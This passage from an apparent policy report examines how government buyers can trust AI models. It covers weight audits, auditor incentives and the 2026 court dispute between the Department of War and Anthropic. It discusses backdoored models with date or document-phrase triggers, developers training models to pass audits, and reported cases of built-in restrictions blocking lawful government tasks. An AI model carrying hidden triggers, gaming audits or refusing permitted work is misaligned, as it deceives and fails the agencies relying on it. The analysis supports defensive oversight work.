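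The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a November report that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, often in ways that are hard to track. It also warned that these models can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". Publishing the weights lets anyone inspect them, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for doing so thoroughly. The tools for finding hidden behaviour are also unreliable, so an agency can't infer much when thousands of people have downloaded a model and none has reported a backdoor.

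### Trusting the auditor instead

One objection to confidential audits is that they only change whom the agency has to trust. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, the company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, see the full report. Outsiders may get a summary or a redacted version. Without the full report, the agency can't check the evidence behind the auditor's conclusions. If the developer also chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has an incentive to please the developer.

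The recipient could rely on several auditors instead of one. If each had a 50% chance of finding a hidden behaviour, and their successes were independent, at least one of three auditors would find it 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time. In practice they would probably use similar tools and miss similar things, and adding auditors would not help against a provably undetectable backdoor. Each extra auditor also makes it more likely that the developer's weights will leak. If each had a 2% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak among three would be almost 6%. Using several auditors protects better against a dishonest auditor than against a flaw that is hard to find, because a developer would have to corrupt all of them.

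Auditors can also publish their methods so that other experts can judge whether those methods would have found anything. But the developer can read them too, and might train its next model to pass the audit. Brundage and colleagues want audits to be transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, but also protected against gaming. An auditor could partly meet both aims by publishing the procedure and keeping the test questions secret, as the evaluators in the double-blind Gemini pilot did with their prompts.

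The agency could also test the auditor by planting a harmless behaviour in an open model, mixing that model with some clean ones, and asking the auditor which is which, as in the auditing games. This would show how often the auditor misses a planted behaviour or raises a false alarm. It wouldn't show that the auditor would be as diligent or honest when auditing a paying developer's model.

Liability would give auditors a reason to be careful, but nobody can sue over a flaw until someone discovers it, and a backdoor may go unnoticed for years or never be triggered. A small auditing firm also couldn't pay for the damage that a sabotaged government system might cause. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices, designed so that victims can still hold someone responsible. They also suggest requiring developers who sell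 to governments to carry insurance for AI risks. Insurers would then have a financial stake in the quality of the audit.

Brundage and colleagues propose other safeguards to keep auditors independent. Auditors would disclose financial ties, people would wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation. It is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit US public companies. The agency would still have to trust this nonprofit, but the nonprofit wouldn't depend on any single developer's business.

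Agencies could encourage this by requiring an audit as a condition of purchase. A report from an auditor who has seen the weights would probably satisfy cautious buyers without their having to demand the weights themselves, which the White House memorandum advises against.

### A buyer that stopped trusting its supplier

The US Department of War had already vetted Anthropic as a supplier before their dispute. The department's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Before March 2026, the department had not identified any supply chain risk from the company.

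The dispute began over contract terms that would let the department use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, replied that suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. After Anthropic refused to lift the two bans, he designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March.

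The department said it feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed to the company's ability to alter the model's weights and safeguards. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny reports that he took the questioning as a reason to doubt whether the company would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. The California court found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department, before the department acted, that he did not object to that use of Claude.

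Anthropic responded to the fear that it would interfere by pointing out that it has no access to deployed models, and the government did not rebut this. The department's version of Claude includes a monitor that assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't affect the model. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael called it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions.

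Anthropic also pointed to the department's own tests of each new version, which the company neither performs nor supervises. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, accepted that many of the department's IT suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected, but she found no articulable reason to suspect Anthropic of planning to do so. In her view, the government was punishing the company for criticising it in public.

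At a May hearing in the parallel case, two of the three appeals judges were more sympathetic to the government. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas saw little point in distinguishing the current model from the one the department would need three months later, since that one "will be totally different". He told Anthropic's lawyer that, even setting aside the worry about a kill switch, the department would still have an unpredictable model. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government's lawyer said the software might contain restrictions the government didn't know about.

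Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company couldn't alter the model without the military's permission, and that a department that didn't trust a product could simply stop buying it. Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

The appeals court ruled for the government by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority did not find that Anthropic had bad intentions. It read the 2018 law behind this designation as covering the risk that anyone might manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever their motive. It also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks government users wanted (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The California record describes one such problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using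 the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic helped fix it, and nothing in the record suggests the agency suspected malice.

Henderson argued in dissent that the law was about subversive and deceptive acts, and that a contractor who openly enforces its restrictions commits neither. The two courts' rulings don't directly contradict each other, because Lin applied a narrower statute that concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under that definition.

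On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse expects the full court to take it, because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

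### What a closed network settles

Part of the disagreement comes from treating several different fears as one. A network with no connection to the developer answers some of them completely and others not at all:

| The buyer's fear | Does a closed network settle it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reads the prompts | Yes | Nothing more needed |
| The developer alters or stops the running model | Yes, unless the model needs outside permission to run | A contract or technical design without such permission |
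| The model refuses lawful tasks | No | Tests that resemble the buyer's own work |
| The delivered weights contain a hidden behaviour | No | An audit of the weights, though it may miss the behaviour |
| The next version is worse or sabotaged | No | A new audit before each replacement |

Anthropic's evidence was strong on the first two fears. The government was right that the last two remained, but they remain with every supplier of such models, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than other black-box AI. The majority answered that the law lets the Secretary decide how to balance those risks. The department could have learned more about what was in the model from an audit, but that might not have ended the dispute, because the two sides also disagreed about who should decide how the military uses it.

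Isolation limits what a hidden behaviour can do, since a model on a closed network can't send secrets to its maker. But the model could still write insecure code or give bad advice. A date could trigger the behaviour without any connection to the maker, as in the sleeper agents, and so could a phrase in a document that the agency itself loads onto the network.

Future versions are a problem even for a buyer who controls when to install them. The department could keep an old Claude model indefinitely, but as Katsas observed, it would soon need a better one. It could reduce the pressure to upgrade quickly by running the old version while auditors examine the new one. That works only if the old version is still good enough and the developer can't switch it off.

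Tamper-proofing can restore that power. Anthropic could say that it had no kill switch because it had handed over a model that ran without its help. If it had sealed Claude in an enclave that needed regular permission to keep running, the department's original fear would have had a technical basis. A model that enforced the ban on mass surveillance by itself would also seem to fit the appeals court's definition of a supply chain risk more easily than a contract clause does. A developer who wants such a seal could let an independent body grant this permission under published rules, so that neither a dispute over contract terms nor the developer's bankruptcy would stop the model.
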